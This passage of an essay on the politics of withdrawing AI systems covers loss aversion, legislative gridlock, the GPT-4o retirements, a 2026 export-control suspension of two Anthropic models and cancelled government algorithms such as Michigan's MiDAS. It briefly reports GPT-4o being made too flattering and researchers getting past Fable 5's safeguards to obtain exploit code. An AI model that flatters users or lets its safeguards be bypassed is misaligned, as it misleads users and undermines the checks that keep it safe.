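Whoever orders a withdrawal takes something away from voters. The political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians usually care more about avoiding blame for unpopular decisions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Politicians can avoid blame by keeping a painful choice off the agenda or passing it to someone else. Passing it on could make a withdrawal more likely, since legislators who would never vote for one might be glad to let an independent regulator order it.

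Voters would also blame an official who failed to prevent a catastrophe, but an official can lose office only once, however great the damage. Suppose a president is otherwise certain to be re-elected. Withdrawing an AI system would create a 10% chance of defeat, and a catastrophe before the election would make defeat certain. A president who cared only about re-election would withdraw the system only if the probability of catastrophe exceeded 1 in 10. In the earlier example, the country would benefit from withdrawal at any probability above 1 in 250. Few presidents care only about re-election, but even one who cared considerably about the public might keep the system when the country would benefit from withdrawing it.

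Lockwood and Rockey (2020), in *Negative Voters?*, provide evidence that voters punish losses more than they reward gains. They compared changes in unemployment in American counties with votes for state governors. The governor's party lost noticeably more votes where unemployment had risen, but gained little or nothing where it had fallen. They also cite a Danish study in which support for the government was about three times as sensitive to a worsening economy as to an improving one.

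Lockwood and Rockey's model predicts that parties in office will change their positions less than challengers when public opinion moves. They tested this on elections to the US House of Representatives from 1980 to 2012, measuring shifts in opinion by changes in each district's presidential vote and estimating candidates' positions from their donors. Incumbent parties did respond significantly less. Lockwood and Rockey do not claim that loss aversion is the only possible reason, and incumbents also have a voting record to defend. But if the pattern holds for AI, challengers will respond first to a change in public opinion, and a withdrawal may have to wait until some of them win.

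### How many people are loss-averse

Much of the evidence for loss aversion comes from university students. *Looming Large or Seeming Small?* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) instead reports three surveys of representative samples of Americans, 3,000 people in all, who made choices for real money. About half were *loss-tolerant*, meaning they put less weight on losses than on equal gains.

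One question offered a coin toss that would win $10 or lose $12. The bet loses money on average, yet 60% of the general public accepted it, compared with 28% of students. Economists surveyed beforehand had expected about 30% in both groups. The public did not simply enjoy gambling, because only 39% chose an even chance of $15 or nothing over a certain $5.90.

This is a serious problem for a model in which every voter has the same λ. A voter who gives losses only 0.8 times the weight of gains will support withdrawing an AI system with a benefit of 10 when its cost is above 8, even though the system is worth keeping until the cost reaches 10. If half the electorate were like this and the other half had a λ of 2, a vote on a system with a cost of 15 would be a tie. If every voter had a λ of 2, the vote to keep it would be unanimous.

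Chapman and colleagues also note that some experiments may exaggerate loss aversion, either through the bets on offer or by failing to separate it from status quo bias. But their own evidence concerns bets of a few dollars. Someone who happily risks $12 may still be very unwilling to lose a tool they use for work or a chatbot they confide in.

Their results suggest that officials may be more loss-averse than the people they govern. Loss aversion was more common among people who scored well on tests of cognitive ability, and only 10% of the economists said they would accept the coin toss themselves. If senior officials resemble economists in this respect, they may overestimate how much the public would mind a withdrawal.

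### The two withdrawals of GPT-4o

OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o is the best-documented case of users resisting the loss of an AI model. OpenAI launched the model in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default for 451 days. On August 7, 2025, it introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users with little warning. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) recounts. TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026) reports that Sam Altman then promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement.

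On January 29, 2026, OpenAI gave users about two weeks' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. They protested again, but the company did not reverse its decision. Even this second withdrawal was incomplete. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could still use the model inside customized versions of ChatGPT until April 3. Developers kept access to an older version for longer.

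*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines the first protest through 1,482 English-language posts written on the social network X between August 6 and 14, 2025. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and 27% described an emotional attachment to it. Some users mourned the model as a friend. A creative professional called losing it without notice a "huge blow to business".

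Lai also found that people objected to how OpenAI had made the change. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to talk about users' rights (27.7% against 14.9%). They were also somewhat more likely to express grief or attachment (19.3% against 13.4%), but that difference could be due to chance. Of the posts that used strong words such as "forced", 51.6% talked about users' rights, although there were only 31 of these posts. Some of the anger may therefore have been a reaction to coercion, which a company could reduce by giving users more notice or a say in the timing.

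All of these posts came from 381 accounts. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers a much larger sample of 61,846 posts in 38 languages by 6,270 accounts, from August 2025 to March 2026. About 40% of the posts that were clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of these, 37% mentioned trust or an emotional relationship, 31% the model's style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. Only 2% of all the classified posts were mainly about alternatives to the model.

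Both samples include only people who chose to post under a protest hashtag, so neither can show how many users wanted GPT-4o back. Wu also used an AI model, GPT-4o mini, to classify the posts. In a check of 200 posts, other models and one human researcher agreed fairly well about the reasons, but Wu had not yet checked the other classifications this way.

A smaller study, *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025), suggests that attachment varies between countries. It examined 150 posts from the first 48 hours and found expressions of attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Naito argues that once many users are attached to a model, its maker has less time to make safety changes without a severe backlash. The sample is too small to show how quickly this happens.

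None of these studies measured loss aversion directly. That would have required comparing what people would pay to get GPT-4o with what they would demand to give it up. Some users may have objected to losing GPT-4o simply because they preferred it to GPT-5, not because they weighed losses more heavily than gains.

### What users lost and what they gained

Many protesters said the newer models lacked GPT-4o's empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this by running GPT-4o and two other OpenAI models through 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, loneliness and suicidal thoughts. An automated judge scored 2,100 replies from 1 to 10. Average empathy scores were almost identical, at 8.73 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, the newest model tested.

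The safety scores did change. GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at detecting a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but worse at avoiding harmful or inappropriate advice (9.28 against 9.70). In a conversation with a minor who was self-harming, GPT-4o's score for crisis detection was only 3.6 early on, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

The difference that the protesters described may still have been real. All the empathy scores were close to the maximum, so the test may have been too easy to separate the models, and people can miss a conversational style that an automated judge doesn't measure. GPT-5-mini is also smaller than the models that most users moved to. But the study shows why such a withdrawal is hard to defend. Users who liked GPT-4o's manner noticed its absence, whereas better crisis detection helps relatively few people, and they might not know that an older model would have missed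 the signs.

OpenAI did not justify the retirement on safety grounds, although it had some reason to worry about the model. According to Wu, it had reversed an April 2025 update that had made GPT-4o too flattering, and later said GPT-5 had reduced unhealthy emotional reliance. In November, an OpenAI employee publicly called GPT-4o insufficiently aligned and said they hoped it would die soon. If these worries were justified, the August protest kept a somewhat dangerous model in use for another six months.

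### Why the protest worked only once

The second protest failed because fewer other users still had something to lose, not because people cared less. Wu found that posting reached its highest level of the period around the February retirement.

In August, OpenAI took away GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for over a year, so a very large number of people lost something familiar on the same day. By January, OpenAI reported that only 0.1% of users were choosing GPT-4o each day. Most of the others had spent almost six months with newer models, and GPT-4o was probably no longer their reference point. Alesina and Passarelli's model of loss aversion would predict this if people adapt within a few months.

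The 0.1% figure makes the remaining group look smaller than it was. If ChatGPT had 500 million users, 0.1% would be 500,000 people. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers, so most users could not have chosen it. Wu also reports that from September 2025 ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had selected. This would have discouraged some of the people who valued GPT-4o most for emotional support.

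OpenAI had also made the replacement more attractive. It said that complaints about losing GPT-4o had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had a warmer personality and more settings for tone. It also gave notice the second time, which may have made the change seem less coercive. Because these changes all came between the two protests, we cannot tell how much each contributed.

The case suggests that a company can greatly reduce resistance to withdrawing a system by first making it optional, then improving its replacement, and removing it only when few people still use it. But OpenAI could choose its own timetable. A government that discovers an imminent danger may not have six months, and if all advanced AI were withdrawn, users would have no similar model to move to. In both situations, the reaction would probably be more like the August protest than the February one.

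### People who lose to AI are loss-averse too

People also lose things to AI, and loss aversion makes them angrier about it. A translator who has just lost most of her clients still thinks of her old income as normal, so she would see withdrawing the system as recovering a loss rather than as an ordinary gain.

The voting example shows how much this matters. The table again assumes a benefit of 10 and an extra weight of 1 on losses.

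| What the voter regards as normal | Feels as losses | Supports withdrawal if the cost is above |
|---|---|---|
| Life with the system, including its costs | The benefits, if the system goes | 20 |
| The system's benefits, but not yet its costs | The benefits if it goes, the costs if it stays | 10 |
| Life before the system | The costs, if the system stays | 5 |

Soon after a system's release, many people are in the last row, where loss aversion strongly favours withdrawal. They move up the table as they come to rely on the system, though someone who has recently lost a job may stay in the middle row for a long time, using AI every day while resenting the loss. Callander argued that governments lose the power to act as an industry grows. Because people get used to a system, governments have another reason to act early, even if the industry spends nothing on politics.

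Blame avoidance can also favour withdrawing AI. Lockwood and Rockey's evidence on unemployment suggests that voters would punish a government that let AI destroy jobs in their area more than they would reward it for jobs that AI created. An official might then see withdrawal, or at least restriction, as the safer choice. Because their losses have already happened, people harmed by AI may also be valuable allies for those who fear a catastrophe.

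This counterforce is weaker when the harm is missing out on something people never had. A graduate who can't find a job because AI now does the work has missed a gain, and by this theory will resent it less than someone who was dismissed for the same reason, even if the two end up equally poor.

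## Decision rules that protect or weaken the status quo

A majority that wants an AI system withdrawn may still be too small to get its way. To pass a law in the United States, supporters normally need a majority in the House of Representatives, 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and the president's signature. If the president vetoes the bill, they need two-thirds of both chambers. The House, the Senate and the president are each a *veto point*, a person or body that must normally agree before policy can change.

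Opponents of a change need far fewer people than its supporters do. They need only a *blocking coalition*, a group large enough to stop a change but not necessarily to pass one. In the U.S. Senate, 41 members can sustain a filibuster, and 34 can uphold a presidential veto. Most AI systems go into service without a vote, so these rules usually protect their continued use.

### Krehbiel's model of gridlock

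Gridlock means that policy stays the same even though a majority would prefer to change it. In *Institutional and Partisan Sources of Gridlock*, the political scientist Keith Krehbiel (1996) argued that supermajority rules make gridlock predictable even when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, although Americans often blame it on divided government.

Magazinnik, in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, describes the order of moves in Krehbiel's model. The median legislator proposes a bill or accepts the current policy. The senator who would cast the deciding vote to end debate then blocks the bill or lets it proceed. If it proceeds, the president signs or vetoes it, and Congress can try to override a veto. At each step, people choose whichever outcome is closer to what they want.

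Suppose senators differ only in how tightly they want to restrict AI systems already in use. Senator 1 wants a restriction level of 1, senator 2 wants 2, and so on up to senator 100, who wants every system withdrawn. The current level is 35, and the president wants 10. Assume opinion in the House is distributed the same way.

Sixty-five senators want a level above 35, which is enough to end debate on a slightly stricter bill. But the president would veto it, and an override needs 67 votes. The 67th vote would have to come from senator 34, who already finds the current level too strict, so the policy stays at 35.

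If voters now elect a president who wants 70, senator 41 has the deciding vote and will accept a level of up to 47, because 47 is as far from 41 as 35 is. Senators in the middle would like about 50 but have to settle for 47.

| Rules | Levels that nobody can change |
|---|---|
| Simple majority, no veto | 50 to 51 |
| 60 votes, no veto | 41 to 60 |
| 60 votes, and a president who wants 10 | 34 to 60 |
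| 60 votes, and a president who wants 70 | 41 to 67 |

Withdrawal is harder to pass than a small tightening of the rules because it is often a yes-or-no decision. Even with the friendlier president, a bill that moved policy from 35 to 61 by withdrawing a whole class of systems would get only 52 votes. Congress might well pass the compromise at 47 instead, which could require stronger safeguards but would leave the systems in use.

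In the model, AI companies also have a reason to accept weak regulation early. If the current level were 20, senator 41 would accept anything up to 62, so a Congress with a friendly president could raise the level to the one its middle members wanted. A mild law that raised the level from 20 to 42 would put it inside the stuck range, where later attempts to tighten it would fail unless opinion in the Senate changed. The same rules would protect a strict law from repeal, so a withdrawal that Congress had ordered would be hard to reverse.

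In *Pivotal Politics* (1998), Krehbiel used the model to explain why the coalitions that pass American laws are usually large and bipartisan. *A gridlock model of the Senate stimulus vote* (Nyhan, 2009) describes the 2009 economic stimulus as a close fit for the model. Democrats held 58 seats and needed 60 votes, and they seem to have moved the bill as far left as the deciding senator would tolerate. Magazinnik illustrates gridlock with family leave, which the middle of Congress wanted but the president would have vetoed. It became law in 1993, within weeks of Bill Clinton's inauguration.

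The model leaves out parties and interest groups, a serious omission here. *Revolving Gridlock*, a study of American policy from Carter to Clinton, describes a bill to raise the minimum wage. Legislators feared offending either the unions or the main business lobbies before an election, and conservative senators filibustered the bill until the Democratic leadership gave up. Pressure groups and veto points can therefore reinforce each other. An industry defending an AI system can concentrate on the few senators whose votes decide the matter, without having to win over the public or even most of the Senate.

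### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The executive branch can act much faster because fewer people have to agree. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. By midnight the company had disabled worldwide access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier.

The Commerce Department used its power over exports to require Anthropic, by letter, to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to the models (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that such an "is informed" letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation needs. The department had sent similar letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never used export controls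 to restrict access to an AI model.

Other departments had no veto either. The State, Defense and Energy departments review companies' applications for export licences. But according to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one.

The industry's lobbying had succeeded ten days before the letter. R Street, a free-market think tank, says President Trump dropped a plan for a 90-day government review of new models after industry leaders argued that it would slow the United States relative to China. The executive order of June 2 instead set up a voluntary 30-day review and ruled out mandatory licensing, but the letter then imposed a licence requirement on one company.

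The government acted after Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic had given it only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Administration officials said the technique gave Fable 5's users the full cyberattack abilities of Mythos 5. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had prompted the letter by raising concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm this, and told the committee that the department had relied on the government's own assessment of the risk.

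Officials also blamed Anthropic's behaviour for the export controls. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official complained that the company had not taken seriously requests to fix the problem. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call had contained no details, only a request to remove Fable 5 within 90 minutes, and that the company had never refused to fix anything.

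Anthropic also disputed the danger. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. This is strong evidence that the demonstration was not unusually dangerous, but it does not rule out that the researchers' technique could have produced something worse. The government did not publish its evidence.

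### Who lost access and who objected

The order covered only foreign nationals, but they included many of Anthropic's employees. Rozenshtein pointed out that the order might have shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so Americans lost access as well. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Foreign governments were among the losers. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost that access within days.

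Professional users organized quickly. By Sunday, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders had signed a letter asking the government to lift the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026). They argued that the order could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them. A separate "Free Fable" letter had more than 30 signers. Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* (2026) reports that they included academics and representatives from Adobe, NVIDIA and Zoom.

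A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23, and the legal case against it was reasonably strong. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in particular countries but restricted foreign nationals from everywhere. It is also doubtful that anything was exported, because someone who sends a question to a model on an American server never receives the model itself. The executive branch can act first on an uncertain reading of the law, but the courts remain a veto point on whether the action lasts.

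### The terms of the return

On June 26, the government allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's finding that there were "appropriate safeguards" for these "trusted partners". Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed offline until the government lifted both sets of controls on June 30.

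In exchange, Stanciuc reports, Anthropic promised to look for security problems and fix them, contribute to standards for later models, and tell the government about any malicious activity. The company also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests. It blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless coding work more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help test them, and computing power for its research.

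The return was conditional. According to Noqta, a technology site, Lutnick warned in his letter that the government could reinstate the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, sees the episode as the start of a licensing system that is voluntary in name only.

### How much the resistance mattered

The speed of the protest fits Olson's theory, since many objectors had clear professional reasons to want the model back. Whether the protest shortened the suspension is much less certain. Anthropic had changed its safeguards and made promises, so officials could say they had got what they wanted. Rozenshtein also expected the government to want a quick settlement, because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. That concern would have favoured the company even without a protest letter.

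The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) cites Politico's interviews with AI industry representatives, who wanted formal rules but worried that lobbying too hard would bring export controls on their companies. The White House had just pressed OpenAI to limit its newest model to about 20 approved partners.

Fear of retaliation can keep even a very large firm from campaigning. In the earlier invented example, a firm with $12 billion at stake expected to gain $20 million from a campaign against withdrawal. If the campaign also created a 1% chance of an order that would cost the firm $5 billion, the expected cost of retaliation would be $50 million, and the firm would do better to stay quiet. An executive that can punish companies one at a time may therefore face less organized resistance than a legislature, though it may also punish them for the wrong reasons.

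The episode is poor evidence about withdrawing advanced AI in general, because it lasted only 18 days, customers could switch to other models, and rivals had something to gain. A long order covering every frontier model would have given companies less to lose by fighting it.

The government withdrew the models with one letter and restored them with another, which suggests that both can happen quickly. Withdrawal by statute would take much longer, but opponents would then need a new law to undo it.

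### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic was already fighting the Defense Department over a different kind of withdrawal. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused to loosen contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which it had never done to an American company.

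Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Urge Trump to Drop Anthropic Supply-Chain Risk Label* (2026) reported in March that groups representing Google, Apple and other technology companies had asked the president to reconsider the label. In June, trade associations urged a federal judge to rule for Anthropic, arguing that the Pentagon had turned a contract dispute into a threat to the whole industry, according to MLex's *Tech trade groups back Anthropic in fight against ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026).

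In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under another law. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

This withdrawal survived organized opposition for much longer than the export controls did. One likely reason is that the government cancelled only its own use of the models, so fewer people had a reason to object. But the dispute was about contract terms rather than a newly discovered danger, so it shows how durable an executive decision can be without showing that the decision was good.

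### Who has to prove that a system is dangerous

When the evidence is uncertain, the result often depends on who has to prove their case. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If the government had too little evidence, the model would stay available.

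Such a standard can keep a system in use long after its expected harm exceeds its value. In the earlier example of a possible $10 trillion catastrophe, withdrawal was worthwhile at any probability above 1 in 250. If a court interpreted the bill as requiring a catastrophe to be more likely than not, the government would need to prove a probability 125 times as high. It would lose even if everyone agreed that the risk was 1 in 20. A court might interpret "imminent" less strictly, but the word also makes it hard to act on a serious danger a year or two away.

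The June letter shows why companies want a demanding standard. The government restricted a firm it was already fighting in court, did not publish its evidence, and reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in an essay that governments should be able to block models if outside assessment found that they posed "unacceptable risks", but with protection against political favouritism. Unacceptable risk is a lower bar than imminent catastrophe. A bill could use published criteria and quick appeals to protect companies from arbitrary orders, without requiring proof that disaster is close.

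The European Union puts more of the burden on the company. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models and, where necessary, to require their makers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can challenge the decision in court, but under the EU's general rules the decision stays in force unless the court suspends it.

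The Commission still has to give reasons, and it may hesitate to restrict a model that European businesses rely on. But it can act without first winning in court. Once it has decided, delay therefore favours withdrawal, whereas under the American bill delay favours the company, because the model remains in use while the two sides argue.

### Permissions that expire

A legislature can also change what happens when its members can't agree. Suppose 55 senators want to withdraw an AI system and 45 want to keep it. The system stays if its permission is permanent, because the 55 lack the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. But if permission expires every two years unless a new law renews it, the 45 can't pass the renewal and the system must be withdrawn.

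The rule can also remove a system that most people want, since 55 senators who supported renewal would still need five more votes. An expiring permission therefore makes the most sense where keeping a dangerous system would be much worse than losing a good one. It may do little to reduce loss aversion, because users can feel the loss of a familiar system as strongly when its licence expires as when the government withdraws it.

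The effect of an expiry date depends largely on who can extend the permission. The European Union approves pesticides for limited periods, and its approval of the weedkiller glyphosate was due to expire in December 2022. The Commission extended it for a year because the safety review was late. In 2023, member states failed to reach the required majority either for or against renewal, and the Commission renewed the approval for ten years. If a regulator could extend an AI licence whenever a review ran late, the expiry date might hardly shift the default from continued use to withdrawal.

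A *sunset clause*, which ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, can work in an industry's favour. In 1994, Congress banned many semi-automatic assault weapons for ten years. Polls in 2004 showed majority support for keeping the ban, but Congress let it expire. A law that withdrew AI systems for ten years could lapse in the same way. Campaigners for withdrawal should want expiry dates on permits to use AI systems, and should be wary of putting one on the ban.

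An expiry date also creates a regular occasion to use what a trial suspension revealed. But it gives the industry a date to prepare for, and the public may have lost interest by then. Callander's argument about growing industries implies that each renewal will be easier to obtain than the last, so the first expiry date should probably come early.

### Closing military bases with a single vote

Congress managed to impose concentrated losses when it closed military bases after the Cold War. A base brings jobs to one district, while taxpayers everywhere share the savings from closing it. A 1977 law had made closures slow and easy to obstruct, and the Pentagon closed hardly any large bases over the next decade.

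Suppose closing a base saves taxpayers $60 million and costs its district $40 million. If the 435 House districts share the saving equally, each gains about $140,000. Few members would fight a colleague over so little, especially if they might need that colleague's help to protect their own base. If Congress instead votes on 30 such closures together, each district's share rises to about $4.1 million, and members from the 405 districts without a base on the list have a much better reason to support the closures.

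Congress created the first commission in 1988 and revised the procedure in 1990. From 1991, each round worked as follows:

1. The Defense Department published its criteria and a list of bases to close or reorganize.
2. An independent commission visited bases, held public hearings and could add or remove names.
3. The president had to accept or reject the whole list, and could send it back once for changes.
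4. If the president accepted it, the list took effect unless Congress passed a resolution rejecting all of it within 45 days.
5. The department had six years to carry out the closures.

In the fourth step, the list's opponents had to build the majority. The president could veto their resolution, so they would probably have needed two-thirds of both chambers. Members whose districts lost a base could vote against the list and blame the commission, knowing that the list would take effect anyway.

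| Round | Major bases closed | Vote on rejecting the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 16 | House: 43 for, 381 against |
| 1991 | 26 | House: 60 for, 364 against |
| 1993 | 28 | Senate: 12 for, 83 against |
| 1995 | 27 | House: 75 for, 343 against |
| 2005 | 22 or 24, depending on the definition | House: 85 for, 324 against |

Some lobbying shifted to the commissions. In 2005, the commission removed a submarine base in Connecticut and a naval shipyard in Maine from the Pentagon's closure list after strong local campaigns. But the commissions limited what lobbying could achieve, because a town that failed to persuade the commission had almost no chance in Congress. The courts offered little help, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1994 that opponents could not sue to challenge the president's approval of a list.

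Congress has not authorized another round of base closures since 2005. The Pentagon asked for one repeatedly during the 2010s, saying it had far more space than it needed. Congress refused partly because of cost. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2012 that the 2005 round had cost about $35 billion instead of the expected $21 billion. The procedure made it hard to rescue a base once a round had begun, but members could still protect all their bases by refusing to authorize one.

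### How well the procedure fits AI

Most members of Congress already agreed that the country had too many military bases and disagreed mainly about which to close. With AI, they often disagree about whether any system is dangerous enough to withdraw. A commission could compare systems by published criteria, but a vote on its list would reopen the argument about how likely the systems are to cause harm.

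A commission's list is also most likely to pass when most districts lose nothing. A list of three little-used AI products might pass easily. If the list included a model that businesses in every district relied on, almost every legislator would hear from someone who stood to lose, and bundling that model with other systems could unite the defenders of all of them. A commission would therefore be more useful for several narrow withdrawals than for a single broad one.

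Each round also took months to decide and years to carry out, whereas a dangerous model might need to go offline the same day. Congress could let a regulator suspend a system immediately and then send the decision to a commission, with the suspension becoming permanent unless Congress rejected it. To avoid what happened after 2005, Congress would have to make the commission permanent at the start, before companies and users knew which of them would lose.

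The closest match is probably AI that the government uses. Agencies run many separate systems, each with its own vendor and officials who rely on it, and most legislators have no stake in any particular one. The government could also stop using such a system without taking a product away from the public.

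## Government AI systems that were cancelled or banned

Governments have cancelled dozens of AI systems that public agencies used to decide whose benefits to stop, whom the police should watch and which families a social worker should visit. Under Olson's theory, the people such systems wrongly flag should have little chance of getting one withdrawn, because they are often poor and rarely know each other, and some never learn that a computer was involved.

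### What ended 61 systems

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identified 61 automated systems that governments had paused, cancelled or banned. Of these, 33 were in North America, 11 in Europe outside the United Kingdom, 10 in the United Kingdom, and 7 in Australia and New Zealand. More than half were in policing and law, and another 12 were meant to detect benefit fraud. Only 31 had gone into regular use. Agencies stopped 12 others during development or after a pilot, and governments banned or placed moratoriums on the remaining 18 in advance.

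The table shows what contributed to these decisions. A system can appear in several rows.

| Factor | Systems |
|---|---|
| The agency doubted that the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by an official body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
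| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| The vendor stopped offering the system | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

The most common factor was the agency's own doubt about whether the system worked. An agency that has these doubts loses little by stopping, much like a company retiring a product that few people use. Outside pressure was more common once a system was in use. Of the 31 withdrawals at that stage, 18 involved an official review or a legal challenge, and 17 involved critical media coverage. At least 13 involved neither a review nor a legal challenge.

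The survey counts only systems that governments stopped, so it cannot show how often a harmful one survives. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, also included campaigns that failed. They studied campaigns against 40 systems, some of them commercial, and 24 of those systems had ended in at least one place. This share does not estimate how often campaigns succeed in general, because they chose campaigns that had left a good public record.

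In most of the 24 cases, the organization in charge chose to stop. Oregon dropped a tool for screening reports of child abuse two weeks after the Associated Press published a story about it. Consumer products were withdrawn faster than systems that agencies used on people who might not know about them. A stand-alone chatbot was also easier to remove than a system that other work depended on. When courts invalidated the algorithms that allocated home care in some American states, officials had to quickly find another way to allocate it.

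When courts or regulators ended a system, the process took much longer, often several years. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to win a settlement over cuts to their clients' care. Slow courts explain some of this delay, but the cases that reach court are also the ones in which the agency has refused to back down.

### Michigan's fraud-detection system

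In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to run its unemployment benefits. The system also looked for fraud and decided most fraud cases without any human review.

MiDAS compared what claimants had reported with their employers' records. Those records showed quarterly pay, so MiDAS averaged it into weekly amounts. Suppose a woman earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter and then lost her job. Averaged over 13 weeks, her pay came to $400 a week, so the system could treat her truthful report of no income in week ten as false.

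As Redden and colleagues describe, the agency then sent a notice to the claimant's account on its system, which someone no longer claiming benefits had little reason to check. If the claimant did not reply within ten days, MiDAS could find them guilty of fraud and demand the money back, plus a penalty of four times the amount. No other state charged more than one and a half times the amount. After a 30-day appeal period, the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

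The agency therefore had a concentrated financial interest in the system's mistakes. Its penalty account grew from $3.1 million at the end of the 2010–11 financial year to $68.8 million in September 2014, though some of this growth may have preceded MiDAS. A 2015 law then let the state spend the money on other purposes.

The usual figure is 40,000 victims, but accounts differ on whether all of them were wrongly accused. Michigan Public (2022) says they were. A news report in the AI Incident Database says the state acknowledged that about 40,000 people had been accused, with an error rate as high as 93%. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that the state had by then confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 fraud findings were false, and was still reviewing others. Some of those affected lost their homes or went bankrupt.

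| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2013 | MiDAS begins deciding fraud cases |
| April 2015 | Claimants sue in federal court |
| September 2015 | The agency stops automated fraud findings, and other claimants file a class action for damages |
| 2016 | The state auditor reports that only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld, and that notices were inadequate |
| January 2017 | The agency apologizes, and a settlement formally bars automated findings |
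| 2017 | The legislature requires people to make fraud decisions |
| July 2017 | An appeals court rejects the class action as too late |
| 2019 | The state's Supreme Court revives it for two of the three named claimants |
| July 2022 | The Supreme Court rules, 4 to 3, that the claimants can seek damages |
| October 2022 | The state agrees to pay $20 million |
| January 2024 | A judge gives the settlement final approval |
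| November 2026 | The state replaces MiDAS |

The agency stopped the automated findings less than two years after they began. Redden and colleagues attribute this to the federal lawsuit and to pressure from the US Department of Labor, which oversees state unemployment programmes. A legal clinic and other local groups had heard from many of the accused and asked the department to investigate. Because the department already had power over the agency, the victims did not need to build an organization large enough to pressure the governor.

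Compensation was much harder to get. Michigan Public reports that the state returned the money it had taken, but two attorneys general fought paying further damages. The second, Dana Nessel, had called the agency's conduct an "egregious act" during the 2018 election campaign, but in office she appealed to the state's Supreme Court to avoid paying for it. In March 2020, the head of a University of Michigan legal clinic told legislators that the agency was still pursuing nearly 20,000 of the people MiDAS had charged for old debts.

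MiDAS itself kept running because the agency needed it to pay benefits. In 2022, the agency chose Deloitte to build a replacement for $78 million, according to Bridge Michigan. The new system opened on November 9, 2026 (Briscoe, 2026, *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system*). By then, the main complaint about MiDAS was that it could not handle large numbers of claims.

### Whether reversal costs more than adoption

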